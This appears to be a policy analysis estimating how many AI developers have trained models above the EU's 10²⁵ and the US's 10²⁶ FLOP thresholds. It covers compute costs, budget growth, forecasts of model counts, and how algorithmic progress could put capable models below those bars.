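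By the end of March 2024, Epoch AI had found 81 models above an older and lower bar, 10²³ FLOP, which only a couple of models had reached before 2020. About a year later it put the number at 324 or more, of which only 156 were notable enough for its main dataset. Counts of notable models therefore become less and less complete as the frontier moves past a bar. The list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP will probably become less complete too as that scale becomes ordinary.

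### Who passed 10²⁶, and when

Rahman and his colleagues calculated in April 2024 that the largest models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP that year if compute kept growing fourfold annually. The first model above 10²⁶ in Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok-3, came out in February 2025, only a couple of months later than they projected. President Trump had revoked Biden's order a few weeks earlier, so no company is publicly known to have released a model above the bar while the order was in force.

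Grok-3 is well above the bar, and Epoch AI marks its compute figure as high-precision. The evidence that a second developer, Anthropic, crossed the bar is much weaker. Epoch AI's central estimate for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is 1.5 × 10²⁶, but it labels that figure speculative. It reasoned that Opus 4 was larger than Anthropic's earlier models, whose compute it could estimate, and that the true figure was probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶, a range that is in good part below the bar.

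Accounts differ most on OpenAI. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in the same month as Grok-3, at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP from its test scores. That would leave OpenAI with no known model above 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025. However, a true figure only 1.6 times higher would cross the bar, and the method's average error is larger than that. Epoch AI's notes are also not quite consistent, since the entry for Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as "next-generation" models of a comparable scale.

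The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, takes the opposite view. Its summary of California's SB 53 says that three models fall within the act's thresholds and lists OpenAI and xAI as examples of their developers. The summary doesn't name the models or give evidence for the count. It also gives the maximum fine as $10 million, which legislators had cut to $1 million before the act passed. The summary is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was above the bar, though OpenAI may well have been.

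Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* gives a third answer, that no current model meets the threshold because it is "several orders of magnitude above current generation training runs". This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, in which all 33 models on the list were within one order of magnitude of 10²⁶ and Grok-3 had passed it seven months before Governor Newsom signed the act. Brookings also estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. SB 53 counts a developer that has only begun a large enough run, but a company whose runs were several orders of magnitude too small would not be close to qualifying. Brookings does not name xAI, the one developer that had clearly crossed the bar.

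By mid-2025, therefore, one developer had almost certainly crossed 10²⁶. According to Epoch AI's central estimates, a second had too, and so had a third if Epoch's figure for GPT-4.5 is too low.

### From mid-2025 to December 2026

Epoch AI's database had grown to more than 3,500 models of all sizes by July 2026, but its published list of models above 10²⁵ still dates from mid-2025. The cumulative count of developers for 2026 is therefore at least twelve if all of Epoch AI's estimates are right, or nine without the three borderline companies.

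Some developers have released enough information for a rough estimate of training compute. Kimi K2, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in July 2025, uses 32 billion parameters for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well short of the European bar.

Alibaba may have been the thirteenth developer to cross the 10²⁵ FLOP bar, with Qwen3-Max, from September 2025. Alibaba announced that the model had more than a trillion parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, but not how many parameters it uses for each token. Its training compute would reach 10²⁵ FLOP if it used at least 46 billion, or a little under 5% of the total. Kimi K2 uses about 3% of its parameters for each token and DeepSeek's V3 about 5.5%, so Qwen3-Max could be on either side of the bar.

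At least one more developer has probably crossed since Huawei. Training at this scale cost only tens of millions of dollars by 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and dozens of companies could afford that. A large enough model from Amazon or Microsoft would raise the number of developers, but Mistral's newer models can't, because Mistral already crossed in 2024.

There is even less evidence at the 10²⁶ bar. The largest known run, Grok 4, came from xAI in July 2025, so it added a model above the bar but no new developer. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing both models in September 2026. Grok 4 probably remains the largest known run because the other leading developers no longer disclose enough to estimate their compute, although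 another possible reason is that they now use more of their compute for things other than a single large run.

Access to chips is the next best evidence. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI considered OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta the best-resourced frontier developers, and estimated that OpenAI alone was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute. All five could almost certainly do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 100,000 A100 chips three months at a realistic 40% of their top speed. These were also the five companies whose largest models Epoch AI had estimated in mid-2025 at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more, so each needed at most to double its training compute to reach 10²⁶.

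Five therefore seems a reasonable guess for the number of developers above 10²⁶ at the end of 2026. But the guess is inferred from capacity, and a company can use its chips to serve customers and run small experiments without doing a run of that size. The guess also leaves out Chinese developers and any company that rents a large cluster for a few months.

The compute estimates for all recent models are highly uncertain. Epoch AI expects the estimates it marks "confident" to be right within a factor of three, those it marks "likely" within a factor of ten, and those it marks "speculative" within a factor of thirty. The two main bars are only a factor of ten apart, so a model with a speculative estimate of 3 × 10²⁵, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale, could be above both or below both.

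### What governments have counted

Regulators can ask for numbers that Epoch AI has to estimate, but they have published very little. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described models with systemic risk as the work of "a handful of companies", while Epoch AI's list implies eleven developers by the end of 2024. The two may be consistent, because the act covers only models on the EU market, and some of the eleven, such as the oil company Aramco, had no obvious European business.

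The Commission does not appear to have published its required list of models with systemic risk as of early December 2026. The published list may have gaps, since Article 52 lets the Commission protect trade secrets and intellectual property. It also won't exactly match a list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, because the Commission can exempt models above that threshold and designate models below it.

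The European Commission must already have a fairly good idea of the number, because providers have had to notify it of their most advanced models since August 2025. Its page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* also says that most of the relevant providers have signed its code of practice, which makes sense only if the Commission knows who those providers are. But the page doesn't name them or give their number.

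In the late summer of 2026, the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 providers. That total doesn't measure how many developers were above the European bar, though it is close to Epoch AI's 33 models. It includes companies far below the bar, because the requests went to providers of general-purpose models of any size. Cornelißen explains that some requests were about safety and others mainly about copyright and transparency. The total may also leave out companies far above the bar, because the requests went chiefly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office. The Commission was in regular contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, and has not disclosed whether either received a formal request.

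Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk, a subset of that group, received additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, dates the first requests to 24 August. The number of providers that got the extra questions would be close to an official count of developers above the bar, though it would omit any that the AI Office approached informally. The Commission has not released the number, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not tell Euractiv which companies had received requests.

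California is unlikely to produce a public count either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists what a frontier developer must put in its transparency report, including a model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, but the list does not include training compute. A developer can also meet the requirement in the ordinary technical documentation it publishes with a model, so the reports may not be identifiable as filings under the act. The state's yearly summaries of safety incidents, which begin in January 2027, will be anonymous and aggregated.

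Counting the companies that publish a risk plan under SB 53 would not establish how many developers have crossed 10²⁶. No official list of these companies appears to be public, and one compiled from company websites could include companies that have not crossed the threshold. As Brookings notes, much of the act turns into law what the major companies already claimed to do, so a company with a published plan may have had one before the act. The list would also omit frontier developers with too little revenue to need a plan.

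Illinois may be the first government to hold a usable register of developers, because its new law requires yearly ownership statements. The FRONTIER Act would create a national register by requiring developers to register. Both measures apply only to developers above a revenue or spending threshold, so neither register would include a small company with one very large model.

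## Why does a fixed bar let in more developers each year?

A developer can cross a fixed bar once it can pay for a large enough training run. That gets easier as computation gets cheaper and budgets grow, and budget growth has mattered much more lately. Chips improve every year, but renting them became more expensive in 2026, while OpenAI's planned spending on compute tripled.

### What a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs

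Epoch AI puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At a realistic 40% of that speed, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million.

Late-2026 rents were higher than $2. The table below repeats the calculation with the 28 November prices from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed. The B200 and B300 are newer and about 2.25 times as fast as the H100 by Nvidia's 16-bit ratings.

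| Chip | Rent per hour | Chip-hours for 10²⁶ FLOP | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, at the round figure | $2.00 | 69 million | $139 million |
| H100 | $2.95 | 69 million | $205 million |
| H200 | $6.88 | 69 million | $478 million |
| B200 | $9.52 | 31 million | $294 million |
| B300 | $10.85 | 31 million | $335 million |

The H100, the oldest chip in the table, is the cheapest way to do the run. To match its cost, a B200 would have to do 3.2 times as much useful work per hour. The newer chips probably rent for more partly because of their memory, which is especially useful for running finished models, and partly because they are scarce.

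These costs are rough estimates. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two hourly H100 prices for the same week in October, $2.74 in completed rentals and $3.53 in advertisements, which would make the run cost $190 million or $245 million. Efficiency affects the cost even more. Epoch AI allows for chips running at 20% to 60% of peak speed, and for 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak. At the November H100 price, the run would cost between about $70 million and $410 million across that range.

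Chip rents rose during most of 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that the price of a chip-hour had risen about 30% that year, most likely because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much capacity. In November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, discussed the rents of old chips on an earnings call. According to Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), customers were renewing long leases on the H100's generation of chips at up to twice the original price, even though Nvidia was shipping its newest systems in volume.

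Prices may have started to fall since then. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus over recent weeks. But only one of the four chips in the table, the B300, got cheaper in the last week of November, so it is too early to call this a lasting fall in prices.

The final training run is also only part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments. A newcomer that worked the same way would need more than $410 million of compute, before salaries, to produce a model with a $205 million final run. Buying the hardware would cost even more. Finishing the final run in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s, which would cost between $0.8 billion and $1.5 billion at Epoch AI's range of $24,000 to $48,000 each, including servers and networking.

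### Five years of better chips

Over longer periods, a dollar buys more computation each year. Epoch AI expects the computation per dollar from chips in the largest training runs to grow by a factor of about 1.3 a year, because leading chips become about 1.4 times as fast each year while their prices rise slightly. It had earlier estimated a factor of 1.4.

If the price-performance of chips improves 1.3-fold a year, a $139 million training run would cost $37 million after five years, and a $205 million run would cost $55 million. At 1.4-fold a year, they would cost $26 million and $38 million. These estimates assume that chip rental prices follow the price-performance of new chips, which they did not do in 2026.

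A fall in the cost of compute to about a quarter over five years would help newcomers, but the two main bars are tenfold apart. If compute per dollar grew 1.3-fold a year, a developer that can just afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP today, and whose budget never grows, would wait almost nine years to afford 10²⁶. At 1.4-fold a year, it would wait almost seven. If developers had only better chips to help them reach the American bar, few would cross it this decade.

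### Larger budgets

The hardware for the largest training run cost about $3 billion at the start of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that this cost has roughly tripled every year. Higher spending, better chips and slightly longer runs together increased the compute of the largest run about 4.6-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, nearly three quarters of that growth came from higher spending.

Spending kept rising in 2026. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for the year, enough for more than 200 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the November price of an H100. NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for one quarter, 110% more than a year earlier. Hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year.

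Most of this money belongs to companies that could already afford to cross the bar. The number of developers above a fixed bar depends more on the budgets of the tenth or thirtieth richest developer, and there is much less evidence about those. Nvidia's rising revenue is weak evidence that budgets are growing more widely, because a few very large customers may account for most of the increase.

### How many developers could pay

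A simple model shows how cheaper chips and larger budgets combine. Suppose few developers have large training budgets and many have small ones, following a power law. The symbols are:

- *C*, the cost today of a run exactly at the bar
- *N₀*, the number of developers that can pay *C* today
- *α*, how quickly developers thin out as budgets rise (a budget twice as large is within reach of 2^*α* times fewer developers)
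- *h*, the yearly growth factor of price-performance
- *g*, the yearly growth factor of every developer's budget

The number of developers with a budget of at least *B* is then *N₀* × (*B*/*C*)^(−*α*). After *t* years the run costs *C*/*h*^*t*, and every budget is *g*^*t* times larger. The developers that can pay are therefore those whose budget today is at least *C*/(*gh*)^*t*, and their number is

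*N*(*t*) = *N₀* × (*gh*)^(*αt*).

The count grows by the same factor, (*gh*)^*α*, every year.

If all developers pay about the same for computation, mid-2025 estimates of the compute used to train each developer's largest model give a rough value for *α*. In these estimates, twelve developers had used 10²⁵ FLOP or more, five had used 5 × 10²⁵ or more, and two had used more than 10²⁶. The first and second counts give an *α* of about 0.5, and the first and third give about 0.8. The second and third give about 1.3, but their thresholds are only a factor of two apart and they involve just five developers, so the scenarios use 0.5 and 0.8.

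In the first scenario below, budgets stay flat and only chips improve, so *g* is 1 and *h* is 1.3. In the second, budgets also grow by 70% a year, as hyperscalers' capital spending has. Both run for five years and start from five developers, the best guess for how many will meet the 10²⁶ threshold at the end of 2026.

| Scenario | *α* = 0.5 | *α* = 0.8 | Same number of developers at every scale |
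|---|---|---|---|
| Flat budgets | 10 | 14 | 11 |
| Budgets grow 70% a year | 36 | 119 | 22 |

The last column replaces the power law with the assumption that every tenfold range of budgets contains the same number of developers. Ten of the twelve developers in mid-2025 had their largest model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, so the calculation uses ten per range. The count then grows by a fixed number of developers each year instead of a fixed factor. It rises by about one a year with flat budgets and by between three and four with growing ones.

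The figure of 119 is probably too high. It requires 119 developers that could already pay for a run of about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly smaller than the runs behind DeepSeek's V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. A power law with a high *α* assumes that there are very many such developers, and there may not be. The forecasts described below also fit the last column's pattern better, at least for models.

All of these figures count developers that could pay, and fewer will choose to. By mid-2025 Microsoft had enough chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP but had no model on Epoch AI's list. A company may see little point in spending $200 million on a model well behind the leaders', particularly if it can adapt another developer's released model or if better algorithms let it meet its needs with a smaller run.

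### Two forecasts for models

Two groups have forecast how many models will be above the fixed bars. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the world's total AI compute and divided it among models. They assumed this total would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of researcher Romeo Dean's 3.4-fold forecast (three quarters) and the 6.3-fold growth in Epoch AI's historical data (one quarter). They also assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

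Next they assumed that the largest run uses between 5% and 50% of a year's training compute. They divided that year's compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest used roughly 90% and those in the next tenfold range down used most of the rest. Finally, they drew models at random from each size range until its compute ran out, and repeated the process 1,000 times.

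Epoch AI first estimated the size of the largest training run by projecting hardware cost, price-performance and run length. It then placed all other models below that run, based on how training compute had been distributed since 2010. In its median scenario, the largest cluster costs $200 billion by 2030, and the number of notable models with known compute released each year grows by 18% annually. In the conservative scenario, the cost of the largest cluster stops growing at $30 billion, and only three models a year come within a factor of ten of the largest. In the aggressive scenario, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion, and there are 56 such models in 2030.

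| By the end of | Above 10²⁵, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶, Kumar and Manning | Above 10²⁶, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 30 (10–80) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | – |
| 2029 | – | – | 235 (61–528) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% intervals, and Epoch AI's run from its conservative scenario to its aggressive one. The two forecasts agree fairly well for the end of 2026, but Epoch AI expects far more models by the end of 2027. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models.

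In Kumar and Manning's forecast, more new models exceed a fixed bar each year than the year before, but the cumulative total does not grow by a constant factor. Each tenfold range of model size receives about ten times as much total compute as the range below it, so each range contains about the same number of new models, roughly fifteen a year. The largest runs grow fourfold annually, which moves another six tenths of a range above the bar. Each year should therefore add about nine more new models than the year before. The forecast's medians for 10²⁵ follow this pattern closely, with 22 new models in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the next three years. The cumulative total nearly doubles in 2025 but grows by only 41% in 2028.

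The forecasts respond differently to changes in their inputs. If Kumar and Manning give Dean's slower growth rate 90% of the weight, their median number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the end of 2028 falls from 81 to 64. With equal weights, it rises to 101. In Epoch AI's forecast, the number of models close to the largest run matters a great deal at first but hardly at all by 2030, because 10²⁶ FLOP would by then be an average size for a notable model.

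### How the forecasts have done

Kumar and Manning's forecast of the number of models above 10²⁵ FLOP was on course in mid-2025. The midpoint between their median forecasts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34 models, and Epoch AI listed 33. This was an easy test, because about 30 of those models were already public when Kumar and Manning published in April.

At 10²⁶ the forecasts look too high so far. Only three publicly known models have a central compute estimate above that bar, and all three (Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4) came out by July 2025. Three is the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025 and less than a third of Epoch AI's median. Nobody has published a full count for 2026, so the forecasts of 24 or 30 models by the end of that year can't be checked yet.

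The largest known run is also far below trend. Growth of 4.6-fold a year from Grok-3 would have produced a run of about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, but Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest. Secrecy probably explains much of the gap. OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, and less than a fifth of them would be enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. If developers have used their extra chips for other work instead of larger runs, both forecasts assume too much growth in single runs.

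Epoch AI's estimate that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 suggests the same conclusion, since Kumar and Manning assumed a faster, 4.1-fold increase. The two figures measure slightly different things, because the assumed rate also allows for a rising share of chips going to AI work.

Both groups tested their methods against past data. Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals contained all the counts for 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted their model to data from those years. Epoch AI's test was stricter because it fitted its model only to data from before the period it was forecasting. Its forecasts of how many new models would appear above four thresholds in 2024 were off by an average of five models when it used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when it used data up to 2019.

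### From models to developers

Both forecasts count models rather than developers. The mid-2025 list had 33 models from twelve developers, an average of 2.75 each, so dividing the forecast number of models by 2.75 gives a simple estimate of the number of developers, shown in the third column of the table below.

| Forecast | Models (median) | Developers at 2.75 models each | Developers if they keep growing more slowly than models |
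|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵, end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) | 165 | 60 | 35 |
| Above 10²⁶, end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) | 81 | 29 | 22 |
| Above 10²⁶, start of 2027 (Epoch AI) | 30 | 11 | 11 |
| Above 10²⁶, start of 2030 (Epoch AI) | 235 | 85 | 44 |

Assuming a constant ratio of models to developers overstates the number of developers, because the ratio has risen from 1.3 at the end of 2023 to two at the end of 2024 and 2.75 six months later. A developer that has crossed a bar usually keeps releasing models, which adds to the model count but not to the number of developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models.

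From the end of 2023 to mid-2025, the number of models grew about eightfold and the number of developers fourfold. The last column assumes that the number of developers will keep growing as the two-thirds power of the number of models. This assumption rests on very few data points, and the most recent ones suggest even slower entry, with only one new developer among eleven new models.

Both forecasts also tend to undercount models, because they leave out those too obscure for the database. Epoch AI warns that the true number of models trained with 100 to 1,000 times less compute than the largest run could be four or more times its projection. The 10²⁶ bar could be that far below the largest run by 2030.

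The converted forecasts give 22 to 29 developers above 10²⁶ at the end of 2028. The budget model gives 11 to 18 if budgets grow by 70% a year. Its estimate is lower mostly because it starts from five developers in 2026, while Kumar and Manning's median for that year implies about nine. Ten to thirty is therefore a fair range if budgets keep growing. With flat budgets, the number would be six to eight.

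### Will concentrated chips keep the number low?

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models before release, argues that there are few models to regulate partly because reaching dangerous capabilities requires large investments. At the time, the leading models cost more than $100 million to train, and on the trend it cites, a single model would cost $1 billion by 2027. The argument is good for the largest runs, which only a few companies can afford, but weaker for a fixed threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP, because the cost of reaching that threshold can fall even while the cost of the largest run rises tenfold.

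A better version of the argument is that if a few owners control most of the chips, perhaps only a few developers can train large models. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone has about a quarter, while all Chinese companies together have just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

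However, developers can rent chips instead of owning them. All five companies except Meta rent out part of their capacity, and OpenAI and Anthropic became leading developers while owning almost none of the chips they use. Epoch AI also attributes a "significant minority" of the world's compute to owners outside the largest cloud companies, the frontier developers and China.

A training run at the 10²⁶ FLOP bar also needs only a small share of the world's AI chips. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running. A 90-day run at the bar needs the equivalent of about 32,000 H100s, or 0.2% of those running. A nine-month run, about the longest that Epoch AI thinks worthwhile, needs only around 11,000.

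Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers used less than half of the running chips. The rest could support about 250 such runs at once, and even the 5% held by Chinese companies could support around thirty. These figures treat all chips as interchangeable, and most of the chips are already in use for other work. Still, a lack of hardware clearly isn't keeping the number of developers above 10²⁶ near five.

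A fixed bar requires a fixed amount of compute, so a developer's shrinking share of the world total does not by itself keep it below the bar. The leaders' share is growing, as OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world total tripled. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and reach about 80% within five years if they and the world total keep growing at those rates. Everyone else's share would fall from 80% to 20%, but their compute would still grow if the world total more than quadrupled over the five years.

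Kumar and Manning's model gives some support to the concentration argument. In their worked example, each tenfold size range contains about 56 models when the largest run takes 5% of all training compute, but only about five when it takes 50%. If leading developers use most of the world's training compute on a few very large runs, there will be fewer models at every scale. The largest run's share has varied a lot, from 46% in 2020 to about 10% in 2024, so recent history doesn't show compute becoming more concentrated in the largest runs.

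Concentration of compute could also keep developers out by raising prices and limiting access. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of one xAI data centre and part of another. The first has chips equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in ten days. Smaller developers must bid against customers like Anthropic. Even xAI, which already has models above the bar, chose to rent these chips out.

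Governments can also restrict access to computing power. In late November 2026, EconoTimes reported that American limits on advanced computing could delay new models from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Moonshot. Z.ai crossed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, but neither company is publicly known to have reached 10²⁶.

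## Can better algorithms put dangerous models below the bar?

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation each year. Even if the first dangerous model takes more than the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a later, equally dangerous model may take far less. How soon this happens depends on how fast algorithms improve, and researchers' estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

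### The same capability for less compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement in training methods that lets a model reach the same capability with less training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* prefers the term "software progress", because much of the improvement may come from better training data. Suppose a capability takes *C₀* FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of *a* every year. After *t* years it takes

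*C*(*t*) = *C₀* / *a*^*t*.

If *a* is three, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today will need 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, in three years. That is below both the European and American bars, and close to what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. At the November 2026 price of an H100, the cost of the run would fall from $205 million to under $8 million.

Algorithmic progress can also be expressed as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year. If *a* is three, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 2023 efficiency. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a highly promising alternative to the plain FLOP count. But a regulator would need to know *a* to use it, and estimates of it vary widely.

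### How fast the requirement falls

The usual figure of three comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed more than 200 test results for models built between 2012 and 2023. Each result measured how well a model predicted the next word in a standard set of texts. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and amount of training data, and let both count for more each year. The best fit implied that the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year.

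Over nine years, that trend compounds to a gain of about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues found no gain that large between any two models in their data, and no compelling evidence that today's methods would let a tiny model match a huge one. They also left out everything developers do after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured what models can do instead of how well they predict text. They combined 38 tests to place 179 models on a single capability scale. To separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes trained in the same way. They compared sizes within a generation to estimate how much capability rises with compute when methods stay fixed, and attributed the remaining improvement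 to better methods. Their central estimate is that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given capability sixfold a year. However, the estimate is fourfold using the Llama 2 models alone and 20-fold using the Llama 3.1 models, and the full range is from 1 to 50.

The most important factor for a legal threshold is how much compute other developers need to repeat something a leading model has already done. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, tries to measure directly how fast that requirement falls. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. Between 2023 and 2025, the requirement fell 60-fold a year on a weighted average across levels, and 16-fold at the median. The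 paper forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Such lines are often based on only a few models. For example, Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that comparison would imply a more than 200 million-fold improvement in efficiency. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year for all stages of training together, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

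At the low end, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models from scratch, using a typical public training recipe and a typical public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. In runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. The joint improvement was only 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han suspect that many of the gains appear only in larger runs.

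| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Range | FLOP needed in three years for what takes 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pretraining of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 paper | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | About 3 | 1.5–64, with updated data | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 paper | Mostly pretraining | 6 | 1–50 | 4.6 × 10²³ |
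| Epoch AI | All training | 10 | 2–50 | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| MIRI | Catching up with an existing model | 20 | 2–200 | 1.3 × 10²² |

Comparing DeepSeek's R1 with GPT-4 gives a rough check on these rates. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1, released in January 2025, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is about a fifth of the compute used for GPT-4, which came out 22 months earlier, and R1 was considerably more capable. The compute needed to match GPT-4 must therefore have fallen at least 2.5-fold a year. A rate of 1.57 looks too low for catching up in practice, and a rate of three looks cautious. There is no similar check on the highest figures, which imply that a university laboratory could match the capabilities of today's largest known models by 2030.

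### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the supposed 22,000-fold gain came from. They took a small modern language model, swapped its components for older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the changes they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested still left the total below 100-fold.

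They attribute most of the rest to changes that help more as training runs grow. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, a standard design for language models before 2017, to Transformers, which nearly all of today's models use. In their experiments, a Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extrapolate that the advantage was about 350-fold at the scale of a notable model in 2023, roughly 10²² FLOP. That is far beyond the range of their experiments, which stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP and used Transformers with at most 29 million parameters.

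Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large budgets more than those with small ones. For training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, they think a decade of progress may have improved efficiency only 20-fold. This is reassuring about hobbyists, but less so about companies just below a legal threshold. A developer training at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the European threshold, uses 300 million times as much compute as those small runs and gets much of the leaders' benefit.

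The finding matters more for choosing the value of *a* in the formula. Much of the historical gain is over LSTMs, and a leading model of 2026 already has it. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger Transformers improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Repeating what a leading model can do therefore takes less compute only if someone finds a new method or better data. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress with model size and data held fixed at only about 1.6-fold a year. If that is typical, most of the compute savings of catch-up developers came from data, post-training and copying.

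Past progress may also be a poor guide to what researchers would find if they had a reason to keep runs small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding about scale, but suggests that the field may have developed methods suited to large runs because its runs kept growing. If so, a threshold that made large runs expensive or illegal would give researchers a stronger reason to look for methods that work well in runs below it.

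### Leaders and followers

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it. In one of the paper's examples, an image classifier cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year, for large developers as well as small ones.

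They illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet build a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, the large investor gets there first, then the company and eventually the individual. By then, the large investor has developed newer capabilities that nobody else can match. If a capability is dangerous, the first developer to reach it will probably be one of the biggest spenders, and so above any reasonable bar. Rules for developers above the bar would then cover the first dangerous model but could miss later models with the same capability from smaller developers.

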